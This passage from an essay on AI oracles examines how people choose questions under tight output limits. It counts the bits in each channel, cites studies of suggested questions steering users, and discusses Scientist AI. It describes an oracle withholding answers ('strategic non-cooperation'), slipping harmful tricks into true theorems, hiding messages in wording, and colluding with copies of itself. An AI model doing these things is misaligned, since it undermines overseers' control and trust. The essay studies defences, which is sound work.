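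Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011), in *The Paradox of the Question*, think the sensible way out is to deny that there are any best questions, since every question might have a better one. They also doubt that Sider's request is unusually risky, because the angel could answer even the plain question "What is the solution to world hunger?" with the true but useless statement that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger.

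The philosophers still have to choose a question. Sider would ask for a true proposition that it would be most beneficial for people to be told, so the angel couldn't just answer "seven". According to Wasserman and Whitcomb, Scott and Scott proposed in 1999 to ask for the answers to all questions that can be put in English. Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, objected that the angel might begin with an endless series of silly truths, and that people might blow up the planet before hearing the truth that would have stopped them. Varzi would ask for a finite list of questions and answers, with the most beneficial first. He admits that this relies on the angel being cooperative, since an uncooperative one could answer in a voice loud enough to kill everyone.

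Wasserman and Whitcomb try to make cooperation unnecessary. They ask for something such that, if the angel told people about it, the telling would benefit them as much as anything he could say. Suppose the angel has secretly named the right thing "Darrel" and answers "Darrel". This answer is false, because hearing the word "Darrel" benefits nobody. An angel who can't lie would have to say something useful. (Their final version is much longer, to cover the case where nothing is maximally beneficial.)

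This is ingenious but less useful with an oracle, which might lie. The closest equivalent is to reward the oracle according to how much people benefit from its answer. People would have to write that measure of success themselves.

The circular reply is easy to prevent, however. As somebody pointed out in the 2012 thread, being able to ask several questions "completely changes the game". People can ask the oracle what to ask and then ask that question, which the philosophers couldn't do because the angel was leaving. They can also write sixteen ordinary questions and let the oracle pick one. Asking what to ask isn't on the list, so the oracle can't return it, and one of the sixteen must be the best or tied for best.

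### Counting the bits in four kinds of help

| Help from the oracle | Example | Bits it adds | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a question | Sound or unsound | 1 | People |
| A choice among M questions | M = 16 | log2 M = 4 | People |
| A choice of one candidate answer to add | From a stock of 256 | 8 | People |
| A question in free text | 100 English words | About 500 | The oracle |

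Suppose doctors have written sixteen yes/no questions about a patient, and only one matters for the treatment. Asking all sixteen would take 16 bits. If the oracle picks a question and answers it, the doctors get the answer they need from 5 bits, four to identify the question and one to answer it. They can also inspect all 32 combinations of question and answer beforehand.

The oracle helps them more if they would have chosen badly by themselves. If the value of questions follows a normal distribution, picking the best of sixteen gains 1.77 standard deviations over a random pick, as it did with research projects. A group that ranked questions as well as the Battleship players did together would gain about 1.57 without help, so the oracle would add only 0.2. People who don't understand their problem would probably rank questions much worse, so the oracle would add more.

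But the oracle can't do better than the best of the sixteen questions. If an ancient physician writes sixteen questions about which bodily fluid to drain, the oracle can only pick the least harmful one.

A one-bit verdict helps even less, because people can't tell from it what is wrong with a question. A physician who learns that it is unsound to ask which fluid to drain might ask which fluid to heat instead. People could submit drafts until one passes. If they submit up to twenty and stop at the first yes, there are 21 possible outcomes, or 4.4 bits, about the same as letting the oracle pick from a list of twenty, and they still have to write the drafts. They also need a way to reward the verdicts. They can check a yes by asking the question and seeing whether the answer helps, but if they drop every question that gets a no, they never find out whether any of those questions were good.

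Letting the oracle add a candidate answer takes more bits than letting it choose from all the candidates at once. Picking one of 256 human-written candidates to add to a list of eight takes 8 bits, and choosing the final answer from the resulting nine takes another 3.2. If people had put all 264 candidates on the list at the start, the oracle could have picked the winner with just over 8 bits. People have to write and inspect the same 264 candidates in both cases.

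With all three kinds of help, people read only words that other people wrote. The oracle chooses among questions but writes none, so human writing is still the bottleneck. People who couldn't write good answers now have to write good questions for the oracle to choose from. Adding another level of choice doesn't help, since sixteen lists of sixteen questions are just one list of 256.

A program can help write the questions. From a thousand substances and a thousand diseases, it can generate a million questions of the form "Does this substance relieve this disease?", and the oracle can pick one and answer it with about 21 bits. Human question writing is then much less of a limit for questions of that form. Even the physician who believed in four fluids could have written the template. But somebody still has to think of the form, and the program doesn't generate any other kind of question.

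Letting the oracle write questions in free text removes the bottleneck, because it can ask about something nobody had thought of. Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries very roughly one bit per letter. At five letters a word, a 100-word question carries about 500 bits, and there are more than 10^150 possible questions of that length. The yes or no that follows adds at most one bit, so nearly all the information people receive from the oracle is in the question.

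### Prompts from a human-written stock

*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well the cautious arrangement works. It describes a search tool that answers questions and also shows users short prompts to think harder. For one kind of prompt, a language model judges whether the user has asked any relevant follow-up questions. The tool then shows a message that either encourages the user to ask some or praises them for having done so. The researchers wrote both messages, and the model's choice between them is one bit. They had tried letting the model write the messages, but the results were noisy and did not consistently meet their standards.

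In the experiment, 146 people spent up to 25 minutes researching either whether to ban social media for people under 16 or whether to allow students to listen to music during exams. For each topic, a comparison group used the same tool without the prompts.

| Average per person | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about social media | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Questions about music in exams | 6.0 | 9.3 |

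The prompts led to a wider range of questions mainly on the music topic, which participants said they were less familiar with. This suggests that prompts could help people who don't know what to ask. But more questions aren't necessarily better ones, and the prompts also made people more confident in their opinions, whether or not those opinions were right. The experiment also doesn't show that the model's choices mattered. The comparison group saw no prompts, so the same prompts in random order might have worked equally well.

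### Alice's last proposal

In Arbital's dialogue about the provability oracle, Bob complains that his colleagues rarely have a theorem to submit. Alice's last idea is to let the oracle suggest theorems. For example, it could show people "the form of a tiling agent", meaning an AI design able to build successors that share its goals.

Bob replies that he would then be very worried about the oracle smuggling in "some deadly trick of decision theory". Letting it suggest theorems gives it "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people design AI. He mentions several tricks that his colleagues have already found, including blackmail and Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff takes over an agent's decisions.

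The checker can't protect against this, because the theorem can be true. Suppose the oracle describes a class of AI designs and proves that every AI in the class passes on its goals unchanged. The proof is valid, and it shows exactly what people wanted to know. But every AI in the class also gives in to large enough threats, which the theorem doesn't mention. Engineers build one because no other design comes with a proof, and a hostile AI later controls it by threatening it.

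If the oracle, rather than a person, chooses the theorem, it also supplies the definitions, and the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from them.

Requiring the oracle to write its suggestions in a formal language doesn't make the channel narrow, since a statement of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 50 can carry 564 bits. But it does prevent the oracle from flattering its readers or pleading with them. Bob's objection is strongest for the use Alice has in mind, theorems about AI design, because people intend to build what those theorems describe. Theorems about prime numbers could carry the same number of bits, but mathematicians don't usually build anything dangerous from them.

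### Can a person check the suggested question?

Free text may be safe if a person reads each suggested question, edits it and decides whether to ask it. A reviewer could reject a question that nobody can score or that is obviously about making weapons. The Battleship results also suggest that people are good at judging questions they couldn't have written, although nobody had chosen those questions to mislead them.

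Requiring a reviewer to approve each question removes little of the oracle's freedom. If the reviewer would accept only one in a thousand of the possible 100-word questions, that removes log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, and leaves 490. To get down to five bits, the reviewer would have to accept only one in 2^495.

It would be better for the reviewer to put the question into their own words, because that would destroy most messages hidden in the oracle's wording. But it would keep the idea behind the question, which is what worried Bob. The reviewer would also have to read the original before rewriting it.

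Experiments on writing assistants suggest that editing protects people from an assistant's influence less than they would expect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of those who used the assistant had shifted towards the side it favoured. Most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them, and warning them before or after the task didn't reduce the shift.

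The assistant influenced people more than the same kind of suggestions shown as plain text, which is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to edit an oracle's drafts. Working on the oracle's question could therefore affect people more than just reading it. Rejecting the suggestions may not prevent this, since Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

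These experiments were about opinions and used deliberately slanted suggestions. An oracle's reviewers would be looking for problems, and a question can contain less argument than an essay, but it can still contain assumptions. "Which of these two treaties would do more to slow AI development?" makes no argument, but it assumes that people should slow AI development with a treaty. A reviewer could approve every word of the question without thinking of the options it leaves out.

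### How suggested questions steer people now

Chatbots already suggest what users might ask next, and many users accept. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 300 people, about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. In 18.3% of the exchanges, the user followed a direction the chatbot had proposed. In another 24.6%, the chatbot made a suggestion that the user didn't follow, so people took up about 43% of the suggestions.

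The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. This is partly because the chatbot started making more suggestions, so the rise does not necessarily mean that users became more willing to follow them.

Karnam and colleagues found that users followed the chatbot's suggestions in 42.3% of the conversations where they treated it as a companion, but in 25.3% of those where they treated it as an adviser, which is closest to how they would use an oracle. The figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the conversations by role. They also don't show that the suggestions did any harm. For example, a user who accepts an offer to turn an answer into a table has followed a suggestion, but may have been about to ask for the table anyway.

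Suggestions probably matter more when people don't know what they are looking for. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people use a search engine's suggested queries mainly to save time, or when they are less sure what information they need. People who asked an oracle what to ask would be unsure in the same way.

An AI that asks questions also affects what people tell it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compares an ordinary health chatbot with one that asks its users for details. People who used the questioning chatbot mostly answered what it asked. People who used the ordinary one were more likely to volunteer information, change the subject or stop earlier. Asking for details is a good way to find out about a rash, and some users in the study by Bean and colleagues needed this help, but it also lets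 the chatbot steer the conversation.

The economist Martino Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, gives the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a restaurant. It asks whether they prefer meat or fish, whether they want somewhere elegant, and how much they want to spend. The user makes the final choice, but the assistant has decided which restaurants they see and in what order. Banchio thinks this works very well if the assistant's goals match the user's, but that it can lead the user somewhere else if they don't.

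Banchio's research also found that an assistant whose interests differ from its users' does best to vary its questions and recommendations at random, because it doesn't know what each user likes. This makes it harder to catch an oracle by looking for a consistent slant in the questions it suggests.

The quality of suggested questions depends heavily on what the model is rewarded for. According to *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), companies want suggested questions to lead conversations in "more fruitful, engaging, or task-completing directions". *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a language model that writes suggestions and is tuned using how often people click on them. A click shows that a question appealed to someone, but it doesn't show that the question was worth asking.

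An oracle rewarded when people approved its questions would try to write appealing ones. If it were rewarded for correct answers, it would suggest easy questions, such as what one plus one is. People would have to wait until they knew how much an answer had helped them, and base the reward on that.

These studies measured what people typed next, and the writing experiments measured what people came to believe. No participant was choosing a high-stakes question for a superintelligent system. Still, the results make it hard to believe that people stay in control of their questions just because they make the final choice.

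### Steering by refusing to answer

An oracle can also influence what people ask without suggesting anything. A provability oracle could do this with the two reactor designs by proving only one safe. It has more influence when there are more designs. Suppose engineers have ten designs for controlling a dangerous AI. They submit a safety theorem about each in turn and plan to build the first design the oracle proves safe. If all ten are safe, the oracle can pick any one of them, or none, which gives it 11 options, or about 3.5 bits of influence.

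*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this "strategic non-cooperation". The oracle withholds answers so that people ask something else, and after enough of these redirections they may carry out a plan it prefers. If it could also choose when to answer, it would have even more influence, so the post proposes setting a deadline, releasing nothing before it, and treating anything later as a refusal.

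The 3.5 bits cover only a choice among designs that the engineers had already written. If the oracle rejects all ten, the engineers will invent an eleventh and probably avoid whatever the ten had in common, so the oracle will have influenced a design it didn't write. To use this influence deliberately, though, it would have to predict how they would react to ten rejections, and they could react in many ways.

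An oracle that may answer "undetermined" can change what people study, even if it has no aims of its own. Nobody can easily check this answer, because it is a claim about what the oracle can work out. If the oracle answers questions about drugs but returns "undetermined" for questions about diet, doctors will ask about drugs. This is reasonable unless diet matters more, in which case they may take a long time to find out.

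If the oracle has no goals beyond the current episode, it has no reason to refuse strategically. The builders limit its output in case they are wrong about its goals.

One remedy in the post is for people to choose which AI to run. If they suspect that an oracle is withholding answers, they can stop using it or try to make it more cooperative. They can also give several AIs problems of different difficulty and look for an AI that fails at problems it should be able to solve. According to the post, this isn't completely safe unless people can reliably predict how hard a question is. They often can't, especially if nobody has solved a similar problem.

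### Fixing the questions in advance

The other remedy is to decide beforehand which question will follow each possible response. When the oracle refuses to answer, people ask the next planned question, so it can't exploit the way they improvise.

With ten yes/no questions, the oracle still gives ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 paths through the plan. But people can look at where each path leads before they start, so the plan in effect turns a conversation into one question with 1,024 possible answers.

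Somebody has to write all the branches. If the oracle can answer yes, no or undetermined, a plan with n steps needs

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(n−1) = (3^n − 1)/2

questions. Six steps need 364 questions, which would take one person about nine weeks at an hour each. Ten steps need 29,524, or about 15 years.

People could save a lot of work by asking the same ten questions in the same order whatever the answers are. They would have to write only ten, and a refusal couldn't affect what they ask next. They would still need to decide in advance what to do with each set of answers, perhaps with a simple scoring rule. But they couldn't follow up on anything they learned.

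A rule that generates the next question is better where one exists. In bit-by-bit extraction, each question adds one more digit to those already found, so one sentence can describe a plan with more branches than anyone could write down. The rule can also cover refusals, for example by requiring people to stop and discard what they have. The oracle could then end the search early but couldn't redirect it.

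Rules like this work when people know in advance what they would ask after any answer. Suppose Le Verrier's contemporaries had asked what kind of explanation Mercury's orbit needed, and the oracle had picked "a fault in the law of gravity". They could have planned a follow-up about whether gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton thought, but hardly one about the curvature of space and time, which general relativity turned out to involve.

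The post admits that this remedy "might severely handicap us" if people can't think of a plan that would prevent a catastrophe even with a powerful enough AI. That seems likely to be the usual case. Writing even one good question about a problem nobody understands is hard, and a plan requires hundreds, all written before people can learn anything from the first answer.

They could revise the plan as they learn, but then the oracle could influence the revisions by choosing what to answer. One compromise would be to have the plan revised by people who see only the answers a checker has verified and never hear which questions the oracle refused, so they couldn't react to the refusals. The oracle would still have some influence because it would choose which answers they saw.

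## Having other AI systems or groups of people write the questions

People can also get help writing their questions from a source other than the oracle. Suppose doctors ask an ordinary chatbot for a list of eight possible treatments, read the list, and give it to the oracle. The oracle still outputs only three bits to pick one. The doctors have also read free text, but from a chatbot they trust more than the oracle.

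Having a helper write the questions works only if it writes better ones than people would, and if people trust it enough to read whatever it writes. As the helper gets stronger, the first requirement becomes easier to meet but the second becomes harder. Doctors can read a weak chatbot's list of treatments fairly safely, because the chatbot probably can't hide a plan in the list and they will notice many of its mistakes. A much stronger system might suggest treatments they had never thought of, but they would be less able to check why it suggested them. If the helper were strong enough, its free text would be as worrying as the oracle's. If people knew how to make such a strong helper trustworthy, they could build the oracle the same way and let it write freely.

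There has to be a level of ability at which a helper that writes the questions is useful but not yet dangerous. Such a level probably exists for some problems, because asking a good question can take less ability than answering it. A medical student can suggest testing for a rare disease without knowing whether the patient has it. But if the right question requires a concept that nobody has, as the right question about Mercury's orbit did in Le Verrier's time, a helper able to supply the concept may also be too strong to trust.

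### AI captains in Battleship

In the yes/no version of Battleship, Grand and colleagues also tested three AI models as captains. They then had each model write up to ten questions at a time, and an ordinary program picked the most informative one. The program kept a sample of boards that fitted everything the captain had seen so far, and favoured questions whose answer would be yes on about half of those boards.

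| Captain | Bits per question, alone | Bits per question, with the program picking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.242 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.499 |
| People | 0.351 | not tested |

A question could yield at most 0.531 bits. GPT-5 reached 89% of that by itself and asked clearly better questions than people did. The two weaker models did worse than people. Almost a fifth of Llama 4 Scout's questions could not have given it any new information.

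When the program picked the question, however, Llama 4 Scout matched GPT-5. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a weak, trusted model to write the questions. The model only has to include one good question among its ten, because a program that people can inspect line by line then finds it.

Better questions alone raised Llama 4 Scout's game score only from 0.367 to 0.393, because the model still aimed its shots badly. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, the score rose to 0.764, and the model beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on the same boards. Its 54 games cost $1.44 in total, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5.

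Grand and colleagues found similar gains in the game Guess Who?, in which the player had eight yes/no questions to identify one of 100 characters. GPT-4o identified the character in 62% of games on its own and in 90% when the program picked its questions and final guess. Llama 4 Scout improved from 30% to 72%.

In both games, programmers can simulate what the truth might be, but an oracle's users may not be able to. Programmers can write code that generates every kind of Battleship board, but nobody in the nineteenth century could have written code that generated a range of possible laws of gravity that included Einstein's. Without such a program, somebody has to judge the ten questions, and the helper's weakness matters again.

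Models newer than GPT-5 are much more capable in general, but they have little room to improve on this measure. AI systems can already ask better questions than most people in a game with known rules. It is harder to tell how well they do when they must also work out what kind of answer to look for.

### Research ideas from AI systems

AI systems can write long lists of options for an oracle to choose from. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents produced 1,601 methods for correcting faults in AI models, such as social bias and violations of privacy, and each method received a score when the agents carried it out. A person working full time, at an hour per method, would take almost ten months to come up with that many. An oracle could pick one of them with about 11 bits.

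The oracle's choice could be useful because there was no obvious quick way to find the best methods. For seven of the faults, methods with more training data did not tend to score much better, with correlations between the amount of data and the score ranging from −0.12 to 0.11. The methods also differed in what they trained the model to do and how they filtered the data, so this comparison doesn't rule out that adding data to a given method would help.

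These faults were well characterised, as the title indicates, and each came with a way to score a method. The agents supplied candidate answers. This is useful because inventing candidates is often the slowest part of formulating a question, but someone else still has to do the other parts.

*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that ran studies with human participants, from the hypothesis to the results. It argues that specialised training narrows the range of hypotheses that human scientists consider, and that AI systems could explore ideas those scientists would leave alone.

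*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cautions that such systems usually choose their experiments from a few kinds that people defined. The robot scientist Adam could choose among certain growth experiments, and many automated laboratories choose temperatures or concentrations within a range that people set. Inventing a new kind of measurement is a different task. Le Verrier's search for a planet near Mercury had the same limitation.

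AI-written ideas can also look better than they are. In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher before anyone tried them, but afterward their scores fell much further than the experts' did, and the lead disappeared. The model was from 2024, so current ones may well do better. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing an AI's questions by how promising they sound.

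### Helpers with the same blind spots

People could ask a second AI to check the first one's questions, but this may help less than it appears to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents that do alignment research, explains that agents tend to make the same mistakes if they share weights, architecture, training data or a reward model. Suppose agents write ten papers, and each gives some evidence that a new AI is safe. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten are wrong.

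The same applies to question writing. Suppose a helper has a 20% chance of leaving the true explanation off its list, and the checker has a 20% chance of overlooking it too. If p is that chance and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both miss it) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If a helper and a checker each miss the explanation 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. If the checker is a copy that always fails when the helper does, both miss it 20% of the time and the check is worthless. Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't solve this. If ten AI systems rate a question and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of 1.8 independent ratings.

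A helper closely related to the oracle is an even worse choice. If the oracle has bad goals, a helper with the same weights might share them, and nobody limits what the helper writes. The two could coordinate without communicating because, as Yudkowsky argued about copies of Christiano's oracle, each could work out what the other would do. The helper's questions would then amount to free-text output from the oracle.

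A related helper with no bad goals could still share a false belief with the oracle. If both believe that fevers come from excess phlegm, the helper will write a list based on that theory and the oracle will see no reason to pick "none of these". Accurate rewards would eventually correct the oracle, but only if people can measure success.

A helper from a different developer would at least have different weights, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so some correlation would remain. Human reviewers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and researchers in one field share methods and assumptions. A mixture of people and unrelated AI systems is probably the best available choice. When Grand and colleagues mapped the questions from their Battleship games, people and models covered overlapping but distinct areas, which is weak evidence that they would overlook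 different things.

Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the rest. If an AI were trained to write questions that reviewers like, its remaining faults would therefore be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Choosing what to ask an oracle is also much like choosing which research directions to pursue, a task they consider hard to supervise, meaning that it has no clear criteria and human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

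### Putting the questions to the public

Having groups of people write the questions avoids most of these problems, since nobody fears that a public suggestion is a hidden message from a superintelligent system. A 2012 proposal was to publish the oracle's questions in advance and put them to a vote.

Publishing the list seems the more valuable half of the proposal. It makes it harder for the oracle's owners to quietly ask how to enrich themselves. It also commits them to the questions before they hear any answers, so the oracle can't steer them by refusing to answer some. Outsiders may also notice missing answers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of spotting a missing answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 readers will spot it, and a 99% chance with 500 readers. Adding readers doesn't help if none of them has the concept needed to spot it.

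Voters can only choose among questions that somebody has already written. The Battleship players ranked questions well as a group, but they all understood the game and had the same goal. Other voters may prefer a question because it affects them or sounds important. Some questions should also stay private, such as which software to search for serious bugs, because publishing them would show attackers where to look.

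Forecasting organisations have more experience of choosing questions for large groups. By one of their standard checks, a question needs rewriting if a clairvoyant would still have to ask what it means. "Will relations between these countries get worse?" fails this check, while "Will either country recall its ambassador before 1 July?" passes. An oracle's question has to pass too, or nobody can calculate the reward. AI systems can help by quickly turning a vague question into many precise ones with dates.

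Precise questions are often about things that don't matter much. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, suggests writing clusters of small questions whose answers together provide evidence about a big one. Some small questions provide far more evidence than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two countries will go to war within five years, and people are considering two questions about the coming year.

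| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of war after yes | Chance of war after no | Information about war (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will their leaders meet? | 50% | 9% | 11% | 0.0008 |
| Will either country call up its reservists? | 10% | 55% | 5% | 0.11 |

The answer to the question about the leaders is harder to predict and carries a full bit, but the answer to the question about reservists gives more than a hundred times as much information about war. To think of the reservist question, people have to know what usually happens before a war. They have no record of what precedes an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a superintelligent AI, so they must guess which early signs would matter.

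### Who writes the claims for Scientist AI

If the designers of Scientist AI succeed in building a predictor without goals, people could rely on its answers without having to limit how many bits they contain, but someone would still have to decide what to ask it.

In the original design, described by Yoshua Bengio and others in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), users have to supply a candidate answer with each question, much as they would for a low-bandwidth oracle. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the system, gives an example in which the user writes "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the system returns a probability of 0.05.

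In the 2025 design, the system writes its own theories to explain the data, using a component called the world model, and works out its probabilities from them. The proposal compares the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. You can measure the height wherever you stand, but you can't be sure there is no higher peak elsewhere. Its designers would therefore also give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. The combined list would be much longer than one written by people alone, but van Fraassen's objection still applies, because the true explanation may not be on it.

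In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that a component that only estimates probabilities can't come up with insightful questions. They assign this job to a separate generator, which also proposes hypotheses and arguments. The generator doesn't have to be neutral, because the estimator judges its output. This reverses the arrangement with the doctors' chatbot, where people trusted the system that wrote the text and restricted the one that answered.

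Having one system generate hypotheses and another estimate their probability is sensible because hypotheses are true or false. Questions aren't, but people could turn the value of a question into a claim, such as "Three months of work on this question will reveal a serious flaw in our plan". The generator could propose thousands of questions, and the estimator could give the probability that the claim is true of each. People would have to write the claim only once, and the result would be something like "Plan Criticism" without the human-written list. A biased generator could still leave out the most important question, and the estimator's probabilities for the others would be correct but wouldn't reveal the omission.

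The most obvious way to get a predictor's help with writing questions is to have it predict what a brilliant scientist would ask. For a public version of the predictor, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule against questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Applied literally, the rule would also block the question about the brilliant scientist.

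The system also does not seek out new information on its own. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions instead of looking for an experiment to tell them apart, so a person who wants such an experiment has to ask about it.

The wording of a question can also matter more than it should. Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance that a drug will cure a patient. Asked in parts, it gives a 50% chance that the infection is bacterial, an 80% chance of a cure if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. These figures imply

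0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

so the answer is 60% or 50% depending on how somebody asks. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that any predictor with this kind of inconsistency gives answers that depend on how people divide up the question. A helper could then choose the division that produces the answer it prefers, without writing anything false. The training method for Scientist AI penalises such inconsistencies, so a well-trained system should give the same answer either way.

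The later design by Bengio and colleagues can return some of its reasoning along with the number. For a mathematical conjecture, its Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each statement is to be true. People who don't know what to ask next could learn a lot from seeing which steps are doubtful. But the sketch is free text, and people would be relying on the argument that training gave the Predictor no goals.

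That argument doesn't cover a system that chooses its own questions. Bengio and colleagues put any initiative the system needs into a separate program that people can inspect, built around the Predictor. Such a program could write a claim, submit it, read the probability and decide what to ask next. The safety case covers the Predictor but not agents that people build on top of it. LawZero lists agentic extensions among its current research directions.
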